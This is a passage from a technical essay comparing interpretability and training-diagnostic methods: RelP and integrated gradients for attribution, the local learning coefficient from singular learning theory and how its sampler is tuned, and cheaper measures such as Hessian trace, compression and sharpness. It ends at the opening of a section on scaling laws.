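The strongest recent competitor to integrated gradients comes from LRP. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. This raised the correlation with exact activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for one type of component in GPT-2 Large, with no extra passes through the model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) used RelP to find circuits of individual neurons. On the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights, normalization factors and part of each activation function as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), this reduces each input's gradient-times-input score from 1 to ½. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, but only by averaging gradients over a path.

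On a grammar task that required the right form of a verb, RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting while using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour nearly perfectly. Arora and colleagues also ran the 2025 benchmark for Llama 3.1, where RelP had an average distance score of 0.08, against 0.10 for integrated gradients over inputs. Plain attribution patching also scored 0.08, and the RelP figure is for its best variant, so RelP has no clear lead on the benchmark. Its advantage is in finding circuits made of neurons, which are much smaller units than the attention heads and whole layers in the benchmark.

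RelP uses some theory, since Arora and colleagues justify the halving with a proof of completeness. But LRP had required scores to add up from the start, and neither that requirement nor the halving depends on the uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients.

### Would someone have averaged gradients anyway?

The 2017 paper on integrated gradients presents the formula as a consequence of axioms, but the same researchers had published it four months earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016). That paper began with a photograph of a camera. The gradient highlighted pixels to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the network's confidence in "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997, so the gradient had highlighted the wrong areas.

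They then dimmed thirty photographs in steps. For most of them, the network's output barely changed above a fifth of full brightness, which explained why the gradient at the original image was uninformative. The gradients of the dimmed images were larger and fell on the camera, so the researchers added them up. Up to that point, they had observed a problem and applied an obvious fix.

The last step drew more on theory. They had several ways to combine the gradients and chose the one whose scores add up to the output. They also cited Aumann and Shapley, and Sundararajan had co-written a 2011 paper that used such path integrals to attribute the values of polynomials. We can't tell from this how long someone without that background would have taken.

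They also tested the formula in ordinary ways. When they deleted the tenth of each image's pixels that a method ranked highest, the network's score fell further with their formula than with the plain gradient. In 82 of 100 images, their formula placed more of its attribution inside a box around the object than the gradient did. But in the end they relied heavily on what they called "eyeballing".

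SmoothGrad, also from Google, appeared in June 2017. Smilkov and colleagues cited integrated gradients, compared their maps with it and combined the two methods, so SmoothGrad was not an independent discovery of averaging. But they averaged to remove fluctuations close to the image, whereas integrated gradients was meant to reach back past the region where the output had levelled off. LRP and DeepLIFT also tried to deal with that levelling off, so several groups were working on the same problem by 2016. Someone would very probably have tried averaging gradients over dimmed images within a few years. They might not have multiplied the result by the distance from the baseline, because Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that this step hides black objects.

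### The premises applied to feature attribution

The reachability premise holds better here than for data attribution. People found Grad-CAM and LRP with little or no derivation, and methods based on them have equalled or beaten integrated gradients in several tests. The tuning premise holds for nearly all the heuristic rules, and for integrated gradients in the choice of baseline. Chargeability makes little difference, because the Google researchers borrowed the mathematics of integrated gradients from economics.

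It took five years to get from Simonyan's gradient maps to the randomization tests, and in that time people judged most maps by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an earlier warning in 2016, when they pointed out that guided backpropagation breaks the axiom of implementation invariance. But LRP breaks it too, and a researcher who had dropped LRP for that reason would have lost the basis of RelP.

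The decisive tests were plain experiments that randomized the weights, retrained without the chosen pixels, or disabled everything outside a circuit. None of them required a theory of deep learning. The first didn't require training a network, so someone could have run it in 2013, the day after making the first gradient map.

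## The learning coefficient: from algebraic geometry to a training diagnostic

The learning coefficient has meaning only within singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed from a theorem in algebraic geometry. Researchers can test a saliency map, by contrast, without any theory of deep learning.

### Why the usual formula fails

A model with more parameters can fit more noise, so statisticians who compare models charge them for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, dates from 1978 and charges every parameter the same amount. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, it approximates the negative log-probability of the data by

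$$nL_n(w^*) + \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples and $w^*$ is the best-fitting parameter setting. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the two conditions behind it. Different settings must produce different predictions, and the expected loss must curve upward in every direction around the true setting. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it doesn't.

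Neural networks fail both conditions. A ReLU unit, for example, passes on only positive inputs. Multiplying everything going into it by 10 and dividing the weights going out by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Any positive factor works, so the best setting is one point on a curve of equally good ones. The loss is flat along that curve, so the Hessian has no inverse. The derivation of BIC treats the loss as a bowl whose volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, which is infinite when the determinant is zero.

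### From Hironaka to Watanabe

The best settings can form something messier than a smooth curve, for example two curves that cross. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can always untangle such crossings. Let $K$ be the excess loss, meaning the loss minus its minimum. Around any best-fitting point, one can find new coordinates $u$ in which

$$K = a(u)\,u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$$

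where $a(u)$ is never zero. The change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor proportional to $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$, up to another factor that is never zero.

Products of powers are easy to integrate, and Watanabe used this to find the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of the settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

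The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The multiplicity $m$ is the number of coordinates that share this value.

If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1, the ordinary value $d/2$. Hironaka's method gives the same answer. Substituting $w_1=u_1$ and $w_2=u_1u_2$ turns the loss into $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ and stretches areas by $|u_1|$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$.

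Now let the loss be $w_1^2w_2^2$. Up to a constant, this is the loss of a tiny two-layer network, $w_1w_2x$, that has to learn to output zero. Every point on either axis is perfect, and the axes cross at the origin. The loss is already a product of powers, with $k=1$ and $h=0$ for both coordinates, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. One can confirm this by calculating the area directly. In the square from $-1$ to 1,

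$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)$$

If the tolerance falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the area of the cross shrinks from 0.224 to 0.032, a factor of about 7. Without the logarithm, it would shrink by a factor of 10. The area of the disc shrinks by a factor of 100.

### Which solutions the theory favours

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over parameter settings according to how well they fit. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight there, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Watanabe showed that

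$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

This is BIC with $\lambda$ in place of $d/2$, plus a small correction. If two solutions fit equally well, the learner gives more weight to the one with the lower $\lambda$, and the difference grows with more data. If the solution with the lower $\lambda$ fits slightly worse, the outcome depends on $n$. Suppose its $\lambda$ is lower by 5 but its loss is higher by 0.001. With 10,000 examples, it gains 46 from the second term and loses 10 from the first, so the learner gives it more weight. With 100,000 examples, it gains 58 and loses 100, so the other solution gets more weight. The switch happens at around 55,000 examples and is called a Bayesian phase transition.

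In this account the amount of data grows, whereas an engineer usually trains on a fixed dataset for more and more steps. Noisy gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling under some conditions, but nobody has proved that training follows the free-energy formula in general.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Finding Hironaka's coordinates for a real network is infeasible. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues present what they believe is the first algorithm guaranteed to find the exact coefficient for any polynomial in just two variables. Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. These bounds match the known exact values when the network has a single input, but can be too high when it has more.

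Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the volume to the neighbourhood of one setting $w^*$ and estimated the exponent by sampling. Their estimator for the LLC is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The average is over settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$$

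A larger $\beta$, the inverse temperature, keeps the samples at lower loss, and a larger $\gamma$ pulls them harder towards the checkpoint.

A short calculation shows why this should work. If the volume below excess loss $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the volume at exactly $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Weighting it by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$ and averaging gives a mean excess loss of $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. The theoretical value of $\beta$ is $1/\log n$. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400, so if the sampled settings have an average loss 0.01 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 724.

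To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

$$\Delta w = \frac{s}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\Big) + \sqrt{s}\,\xi$$

where $s$ is the step size, $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch of examples and $\xi$ is random noise. A step costs about as much as a training step.

### What people adjust

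The table compares what theory says about each setting with values that researchers have used. Step sizes for different models aren't directly comparable.

| Setting | From theory | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | $1/\log n$ | $1/\log n$; $1/\log 100$; $n\beta=30$ |
| Pull $\gamma$ | no value; a conjecture that suitable values exist | 0.01 to 100 |
| Step size | small enough to be stable | 0.00000002 to 0.003 |
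| Steps in one run of the sampler | enough for the loss to settle | 200 to 50,000 |
| Early steps thrown away | those before the loss settles | up to 90 per cent |

Theory gives a definite value only for $\beta$, and researchers don't always use it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used an $n\beta$ of 30, which the researchers picked from a calibration sweep. The theoretical rule gives that value for a dataset of about 150 examples, but each batch alone held 1,024. The researchers also looked at the loss curve to choose how many early steps to discard, and discarded 2,500 of 4,000.

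The pull substitutes for a hard boundary around the checkpoint. If it is too weak, the sampler moves too far from the checkpoint, and if it is too strong, it outweighs the loss the sampler is supposed to measure. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this substitution gives the right coefficient under some conditions on the pull's strength, $\gamma$. They recommend values from 1 to 10 when sampling goes wrong, though they used 100 for a digit classifier and a small language model.

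In their experience, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step can make the calculation numerically unstable. They recommend monitoring the probability that older sampling methods would accept each step, and aiming for 0.90 to 0.95. They had to choose the step size again for each range of model sizes. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), step sizes tuned for numerical stability differ by a factor of 300 across five experiments.

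Checkpoints cause another problem because the theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the expected loss, and in the middle of training it usually isn't. The sampler may then find settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate comes out negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes runs in which the sampler moved to a different solution. The researchers chose a step size by hand for each group of similar solutions so that most runs passed a check. In their image experiments, Lau and colleagues deleted negative and diverging estimates by hand. They say these were too rare to change the curves.

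Using small batches instead of the full dataset seems to introduce less error. On a small network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the batch estimates agreed with those from a standard sampler that uses every example, and they took much less time.

Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the true LLC, but it makes the loss very steep in some directions and shallow in others, so plain SGLD needs tiny steps. Preconditioning fixes this by using different step sizes in different directions. Lau and colleagues used it and got the same estimate as they varied the rescaling factor over eight orders of magnitude. But they set the preconditioner by hand from the known rescaling factor, and in ordinary use the sampler would have to learn the preconditioner.

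### No proof that the sampler converges

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) examined whether SGLD is guaranteed to sample from the right distribution. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Even a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, violates this condition. With $N$ layers, its loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the gradient grows too fast once there are two layers. Mathematicians had already proved that such growth makes the sampler diverge when it uses every example at each step.

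In practice, people run the sampler for a limited time near a checkpoint, where it often works. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that why it works is an open problem. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves a bound on how far the sampler's path shifts when one simplifies the data distribution. But the proof assumes that the pull $\gamma$ is larger than $n\beta$ times a bound on the curvature, so the pull dominates the loss, and it doesn't show that the path under either distribution leads to the right estimate.

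### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are useful for testing the estimator because Miki Aoyagi has worked out their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values. This is strong evidence that the estimator can work at scale. However, the team's advice on choosing the estimator's settings came largely from experience with these same networks, so it may suit other architectures less well. Hitchcock and Hoogland also point out that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the best-fitting sets of parameters, so a randomly chosen set may have a higher one.

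Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter test, using networks whose exact coefficient they knew at each chosen setting, and compared five samplers. Each could give the right average at some step size. But many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average, at least on the most degenerate settings of networks with 10 million parameters. Two samplers that adapt the step to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred the one based on RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, because it fails conspicuously when the step is too large. On a small language model, SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning.

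Nobody knows the exact learning coefficient of a large language model, but Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) provide an indirect check on estimates of it in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. In Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that networks with higher estimates were generally harder to compress.

### Stages in training

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values (momentum carries part of each step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and a higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so the LLC revealed differences between these networks that the training loss didn't. The LLC estimates are far below the ordinary $d/2$. For example, the estimate for a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters was about 1,000.

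*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland and colleagues, then tracked the LLC through the training of small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on ordinary text and on an artificial regression task. The researchers divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve changed direction. Most of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's internal computation or behaviour, so they are more than an artefact of the sampler, although some didn't match anything the researchers recognized. In the later study of transient structure, estimating the LLC throughout one training run took only about an hour on a TPU, a specialized processor.

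George Wang and colleagues refined the LLC by letting only some of the weights vary, which gives each attention head its own curve. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. According to Kurumadani, Wang and colleagues used these curves to analyse how heads differentiate and specialize during training. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated such curves for single heads in a four-layer transformer, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent results and plain SGLD didn't.

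The same kind of sampling can also score training data, as in the Bayesian influence functions of Kreer, Hoogland and colleagues.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early and then, much later and quite suddenly, starts to get new examples right. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied grokking in networks with one hidden layer that learned to add numbers modulo a prime. In curves averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC, which they estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, while training accuracy barely moved. A simpler measure, the trace of the Hessian, followed much the same path until grokking was over.

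They also derived a formula for the LLC of the final network, $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$, where $K$ is the number of hidden units and $p$ is the prime. The measured values rose linearly with both $K$ and $p$, as the formula predicts. But the network has $3pK$ parameters, so the formula equals half the parameter count minus $K/2$. Any measure proportional to the number of parameters would have passed this test.

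The formulas don't explain the decline either. For the network in the 100-seed experiment, with $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, they give an LLC of 80,896 for the final solution and at most 27,136 for the earlier, memorizing one. Taken literally, they imply that the LLC should have gone up. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 27,136 bound treats the first layer as frozen, and the 80,896 figure would be lower if many of the trained hidden units were redundant. The evidence for a link between the LLC and grokking therefore comes from the measured curve, with little support from the theory.

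### Does the theory only explain after the fact?

Supporters of singular learning theory have hoped that it could explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. In 2023 Joar Skalse criticized this explanation as a tautology. A low $\lambda$ means that a solution takes up a lot of parameter space, and a Bayesian learner prefers such solutions. Saying that a network learned a function because the function had a low $\lambda$ just restates this preference, unless somebody can show independently that simple functions have low coefficients.

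Lau and colleagues accept this. They reply that the LLC measures how complex a solution is for one particular model, which may differ from how complex the task is. They even constructed a model that gets the two the wrong way round:

$$f(x,w) = w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random look-up table. Near $w=0$, where the model computes the table, the loss is proportional to $w^{16}$, so $\lambda$ is $1/16$. Near $w=1$, where it computes the identity, the loss is quadratic, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$. Because the table has the lower $\lambda$, the model is biased toward it. They add that the example is contrived, because the weights of a real network work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. A low LLC may correspond to simplicity in real networks, but they leave this to future work.

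The reply is a good defence of the LLC as a diagnostic, since a thermometer is useful without a theory of why the room is warm. But accepting it means giving up the larger explanation, at least for now. The diagnostic has a milder version of the same weakness, because researchers have mostly compared LLC curves with behavioural changes they could already observe. Predicting a change before it appears in behaviour would be much better evidence, but AISI still lists that as an open problem.

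### How much was tuned, and what to charge

The tuning premise is truer of the LLC than of integrated gradients or influence functions. The quantity, the estimator and a value for $\beta$ came from theory. People tune the other settings until the sampler's loss curve is flat and few runs diverge, and some also tune $\beta$. A badly chosen step size may make the estimate meaningless. A flat curve shows that the sampler has settled, but possibly in the wrong place. The rank order of checkpoints is probably more trustworthy than the estimates themselves, provided that the settings are the same for every checkpoint.

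However, this tuning has taken little compute. Lau and colleagues used about 470 GPU-hours for all their experiments, and they say that the search for settings added little. The tuning also had target values only because Aoyagi had calculated exact coefficients, which required the theory.

The premise that the theory's cost can be charged to the LLC holds in part. Hironaka proved his theorem to solve a problem in geometry, so none of its cost counts toward the LLC. A modest share of the cost of Watanabe's theory counts, because statisticians also use the theory to choose between models in fields such as epidemiology and neuroscience. Researchers did most of the work since 2023 on local coefficients and samplers to study neural networks, so the cost of that work belongs to the LLC. That cost is still growing, while the effect of $\gamma$ and the convergence of the sampler remain unproven.

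Whether that money was well spent depends on what someone working by trial and error could have found without it. Adding random noise to the weights and recording how much the loss rises is an obvious thing to try, and Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator closely resembles existing measures of this kind. They argue that the usual choice, noise of the same size in every direction, is wrong for singular models. They are right if the goal is to estimate $\lambda$ itself, but detecting when a network changes may not require it.

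## Cheaper measures of what changes during training

To detect when a network starts solving its task in a new way, a researcher can use any number that changes at that point and stays steady otherwise, not only the learning coefficient. Someone who knew no algebraic geometry would have had several candidates to try.

### Curvature

Multiplying a network's Hessian $H$ by a vector takes about as much compute as calculating two gradients. Repeating the multiplication turns almost any starting vector towards the direction of strongest curvature, which gives the largest eigenvalue. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, can be estimated by averaging $v^\top Hv$ over random vectors $v$ with entries of 1 and −1. For an image network, *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) used 100 random vectors for the trace and up to 500 iterations for the 50 largest eigenvalues.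 *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids second derivatives by using an identity that replaces the trace with the average squared length of certain gradients.

Curvature can show that there is still a way to reduce the loss when the loss curve is nearly flat. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) followed networks through a plateau, a long stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. In one network, the largest curvature eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005, so the loss still curved slightly downward in at least one direction. After training converged, the smallest eigenvalue became slightly positive. The sign was the same for every batch size and number of iterations tested. However, a negative eigenvalue doesn't show when the network will leave the plateau.

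The main defect of these measures is that they depend on how the weights are scaled. For example, suppose the network $w_1w_2x$ has to learn to output $x$, with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second. The largest eigenvalue equals the trace at both settings, because the other eigenvalue is zero.

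Counting the near-zero eigenvalues avoids this problem, since both settings have exactly one. Half the number of non-zero eigenvalues is ½, which is also the LLC. Cullen and colleagues prove a similar result for networks that stay close to their starting parameters, where the LLC is half the rank of a curvature matrix. Halving the number of non-zero eigenvalues fails for a loss such as $w^4$, where it gives 0 although the learning coefficient is ¼. Few eigenvalues in a real network are exactly zero, so the researcher also has to choose a cutoff, and rescaling the weights can move eigenvalues across it.

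### Norms, compression and behaviour

Computing the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, requires no data. Cullen and colleagues cite work that links this norm to grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules.

An engineer can measure how compressible a network is by rounding its weights more coarsely (quantization) or deleting more of them (pruning) until the loss rises substantially. A network that relies on only a small part of its capacity should tolerate more compression. Rounding requires only forward passes, but pruning can also involve retraining. Urdshals and colleagues, for example, removed attention heads at random from language models, then retrained the models for 1,000 steps before measuring the loss.

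A behavioural probe is a fixed set of questions that the researcher puts to every checkpoint, so it can only detect changes in behaviour that somebody thought to test. Counting only perfect answers can make a steady improvement look like a jump. If an answer has five words and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is $p^5$, which rises from 3 to 59 per cent as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Recording the probability the model assigns to each correct word avoids this problem.

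Progress measures built from a known circuit can show a mechanism forming before behaviour changes. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo a prime. It represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They then measured the loss at earlier checkpoints, first with only those frequencies left in the output and then with those frequencies removed. The circuit had grown gradually, well before accuracy on new sums rose sharply. These measurements need little computing, but the researchers first had to reverse-engineer the finished network, so the method can't be used to detect in advance a mechanism nobody has seen before.

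The table gives rough costs for one checkpoint. The LLC figures count the sampler's steps in the two comparisons described below.

| Measure | Work for one checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | one pass over the weights |
| Behavioural probe | one forward pass per question, more for long answers |
| Known circuit | a few forward passes, after the reverse-engineering |
| Quantization | forward passes for each coarseness tried |
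| Pruning with retraining | 1,000 training steps for each fraction tried |
| Largest eigenvalue | about 50 Hessian-vector products |
| Trace | about 100 Hessian-vector products |
| Near-zero eigenvalues | an estimate of the whole spectrum, often hundreds of products |
| LLC | 400 to 2,100 gradient steps |

### A search through forty measures

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) reports something close to a theory-free search for such measures, though the goal was instead to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The study tested more than 40 measures in the same way, some taken from theorems and some from observation.

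They varied seven hyperparameters, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each. That gave 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They trained the networks to the same low loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted the gap.

They scored each measure by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A measure could do well on this simply by detecting depth, so they also computed a second score, $\Psi$, from networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. A measure that tracked depth perfectly and guessed otherwise would get 0.362 on the first score but only 0.11 on the second. These are some of the results:

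| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness, original version | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Random noise, scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

Sharpness measures did best overall. They measure how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error passes 10 per cent. In the best version, the size of the move depends on the size of each weight. Its $\tau$ means that it ranked about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. The spectral bound, which came from a theorem, ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly. Theory gives a tighter bound for random noise than for the worst direction, but measures based on the worst direction predicted the gap better. The search therefore corrected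 theory in two places, although many of the candidate measures came from theory.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because a measure that ranks networks correctly under most kinds of change can still get a good average if it ranks them backwards under one. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each by its worst result. None did better than a coin toss, and each got the direction wrong every time under at least one kind of change. Most were reliable when the amount of training data changed, but none was reliable for changes in width and depth.

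Even the success with training data depends on the optimizer. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and computed the path norm, which sums the products of weights along every route through the network. With one optimizer, the norm fell steadily as they added data. With another, it fell and then rose, although the test error hardly differed. The norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, falling slowly with the first optimizer and rising about a hundredfold over the course of training with the second. This is a serious fault for anyone monitoring checkpoints, because the norm changes when the network's answers may have stopped changing.

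Zhang and Louis got better results from a theoretical quantity, the probability that random weights happen to fit the training data. Like the learning coefficient, it is based on a volume of good parameters. But it doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it can't track how a network changes during training.

### The LLC beside its rivals

Few studies seem to have run both the LLC and less compute-intensive measures on the same checkpoints. The closest comparison is the grokking experiment by Cullen and colleagues, in which the Hessian trace followed the LLC through the transition until accuracy levelled off. The LLC then kept falling to a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

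The trace was as good as the LLC for spotting the transition, and it probably took less compute. The LLC took three runs of 700 sampling steps, or 2,100 gradients, while 100 Hessian-vector products take about as much compute as 200 gradients on batches of the same size. Cullen and colleagues interpret the curves' later separation as a sign that the network becomes simpler while the loss gets steeper in the directions it still uses. That is plausible, but they didn't check it against the network's internal workings, so the experiment doesn't show which curve to believe at that stage.

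Urdshals and colleagues tested compression on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40 per cent. The number of levels at that point rose linearly with the LLC, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, though this covers only the checkpoints they included in the fit. The relationship was looser when they compressed the models by factorizing weight matrices, and the pruning results were too irregular to compare.

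This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of the models both the LLC and the number of levels rose smoothly throughout training. The researchers' plots of levels against training step look much like their plots against the LLC, so training step might have correlated with the number of levels nearly as well as the LLC did.

The theory also fits the data only loosely. Under the theory, the number of bits per weight should grow in proportion to the LLC, but the straight lines are for the number of levels, and bits are the logarithm of that number. With an LLC of a few hundred and 6.9 billion weights, the leading term of the formula allows less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The formula is also meant for very small rises in loss, and a rise of 0.5 isn't small. Most of the team works at Timaeus, which develops the LLC, though they list its problems candidly.

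If compression does track the LLC, the result also favours using compression, which takes less compute. One LLC estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor, whereas rounding needs no gradients.

### Could a search have found the estimator?

The LLC estimator perturbs the weights and records how much the loss rises. The measure that won the 2019 test is based on how large a perturbation it takes to raise the loss by a fixed amount. So a search that didn't use singular learning theory arrived at the same basic idea and picked it out from dozens of others.

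The perturbations differ, however, and the difference matters. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvatures $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ in different directions. Noise of the same size $\sigma$ in every direction raises the loss on average by

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2(h_1+h_2+\cdots)$$

which is the trace again, up to a constant. The LLC's sampler instead spreads out less in steep directions and more in shallow ones. Without the pull towards the checkpoint, every curved direction adds exactly ½ to the estimate, however steep it is. The trace therefore measures total steepness, and the LLC counts directions. If a network grows steeper along directions it already uses, only the trace rises, which fits the interpretation that Cullen and colleagues give of their late checkpoints.

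In practice the sampler does include a pull of strength $\gamma$. In a bowl, the estimate then becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i+\gamma/(n\beta)}$$

This is half the effective dimension from the analysis of TRAK's projections, with $\gamma/(n\beta)$ as the damping. Urdshals and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 300 and an $n\beta$ of 30, so directions with curvature far below 10 would contribute little, which may partly explain why their estimates are only in the hundreds. David MacKay used such a count for neural networks in 1992, calling it the effective number of parameters. He derived it from ordinary Bayesian statistics, not by blind search, but he didn't need Hironaka's or Watanabe's work. The LLC adds something new where the loss isn't bowl-shaped, and neither comparison measured how much of the estimate comes from such places.

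Without the theory, someone searching by trial and error would have had no reason to multiply the rise in loss by $n\beta$. This hardly matters within one training run, because multiplying every checkpoint's value by the same constant doesn't change the shape of the curve. Urdshals and colleagues also couldn't use the theoretical value, because it made their estimates unstable.

The LLC's invariance to rescaling is a more substantial gain, but noise proportional to each weight is also invariant to simple rescaling. In the example of $w_1w_2x$, proportional noise raises the loss equally at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). On Pythia, proportional noise largely tracked the LLC, while the results for fixed-size noise were more complicated. Jiang and colleagues adopted proportional perturbations for the practical reason that a fixed-size perturbation flips the sign of many small weights. Invariance isn't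 enough by itself, though, since the path norm is also unaffected by rescaling between layers and still drifts.

The exact values that theory provides are the hardest to replace. Researchers knew the learning coefficients of deep linear networks and used them to find out when the sampler goes wrong. Someone working by trial and error would have needed another standard, such as the point in training when a known circuit forms. They could have scored the LLC, the trace and proportional noise by how early and how reliably each detects that point. Cullen and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of arithmetic as the ones Nanda's group had reverse-engineered, but compared the LLC with loss, accuracy and the trace rather than with the growth of a circuit.

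## Scaling laws: extrapolating from small models to large ones

The LLC and its alternatives all require a network that is already being trained. Scaling laws, by contrast, are used beforehand. Before paying for a large training run, engineers forecast its loss by fitting a curve, nearly always a power law plus a constant, to the losses of several small models. Theorists had derived curves of that shape by the early 1990s, but only for simple learners, and with slopes that proved far too steep for deep networks.

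### Learning curves before deep learning

Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of his own memory in 1885, and by 1899 psychologists were plotting the progress of telegraph operators. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) recounts this history and notes that the learning machines of the 1950s and 1960s improved along the same kinds of curve. Researchers explained the curves in incompatible ways, borrowing from radioactive decay, game theory and the limits of communication channels. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie denied that any general curve existed, arguing that everything depends on what the learner already knows.

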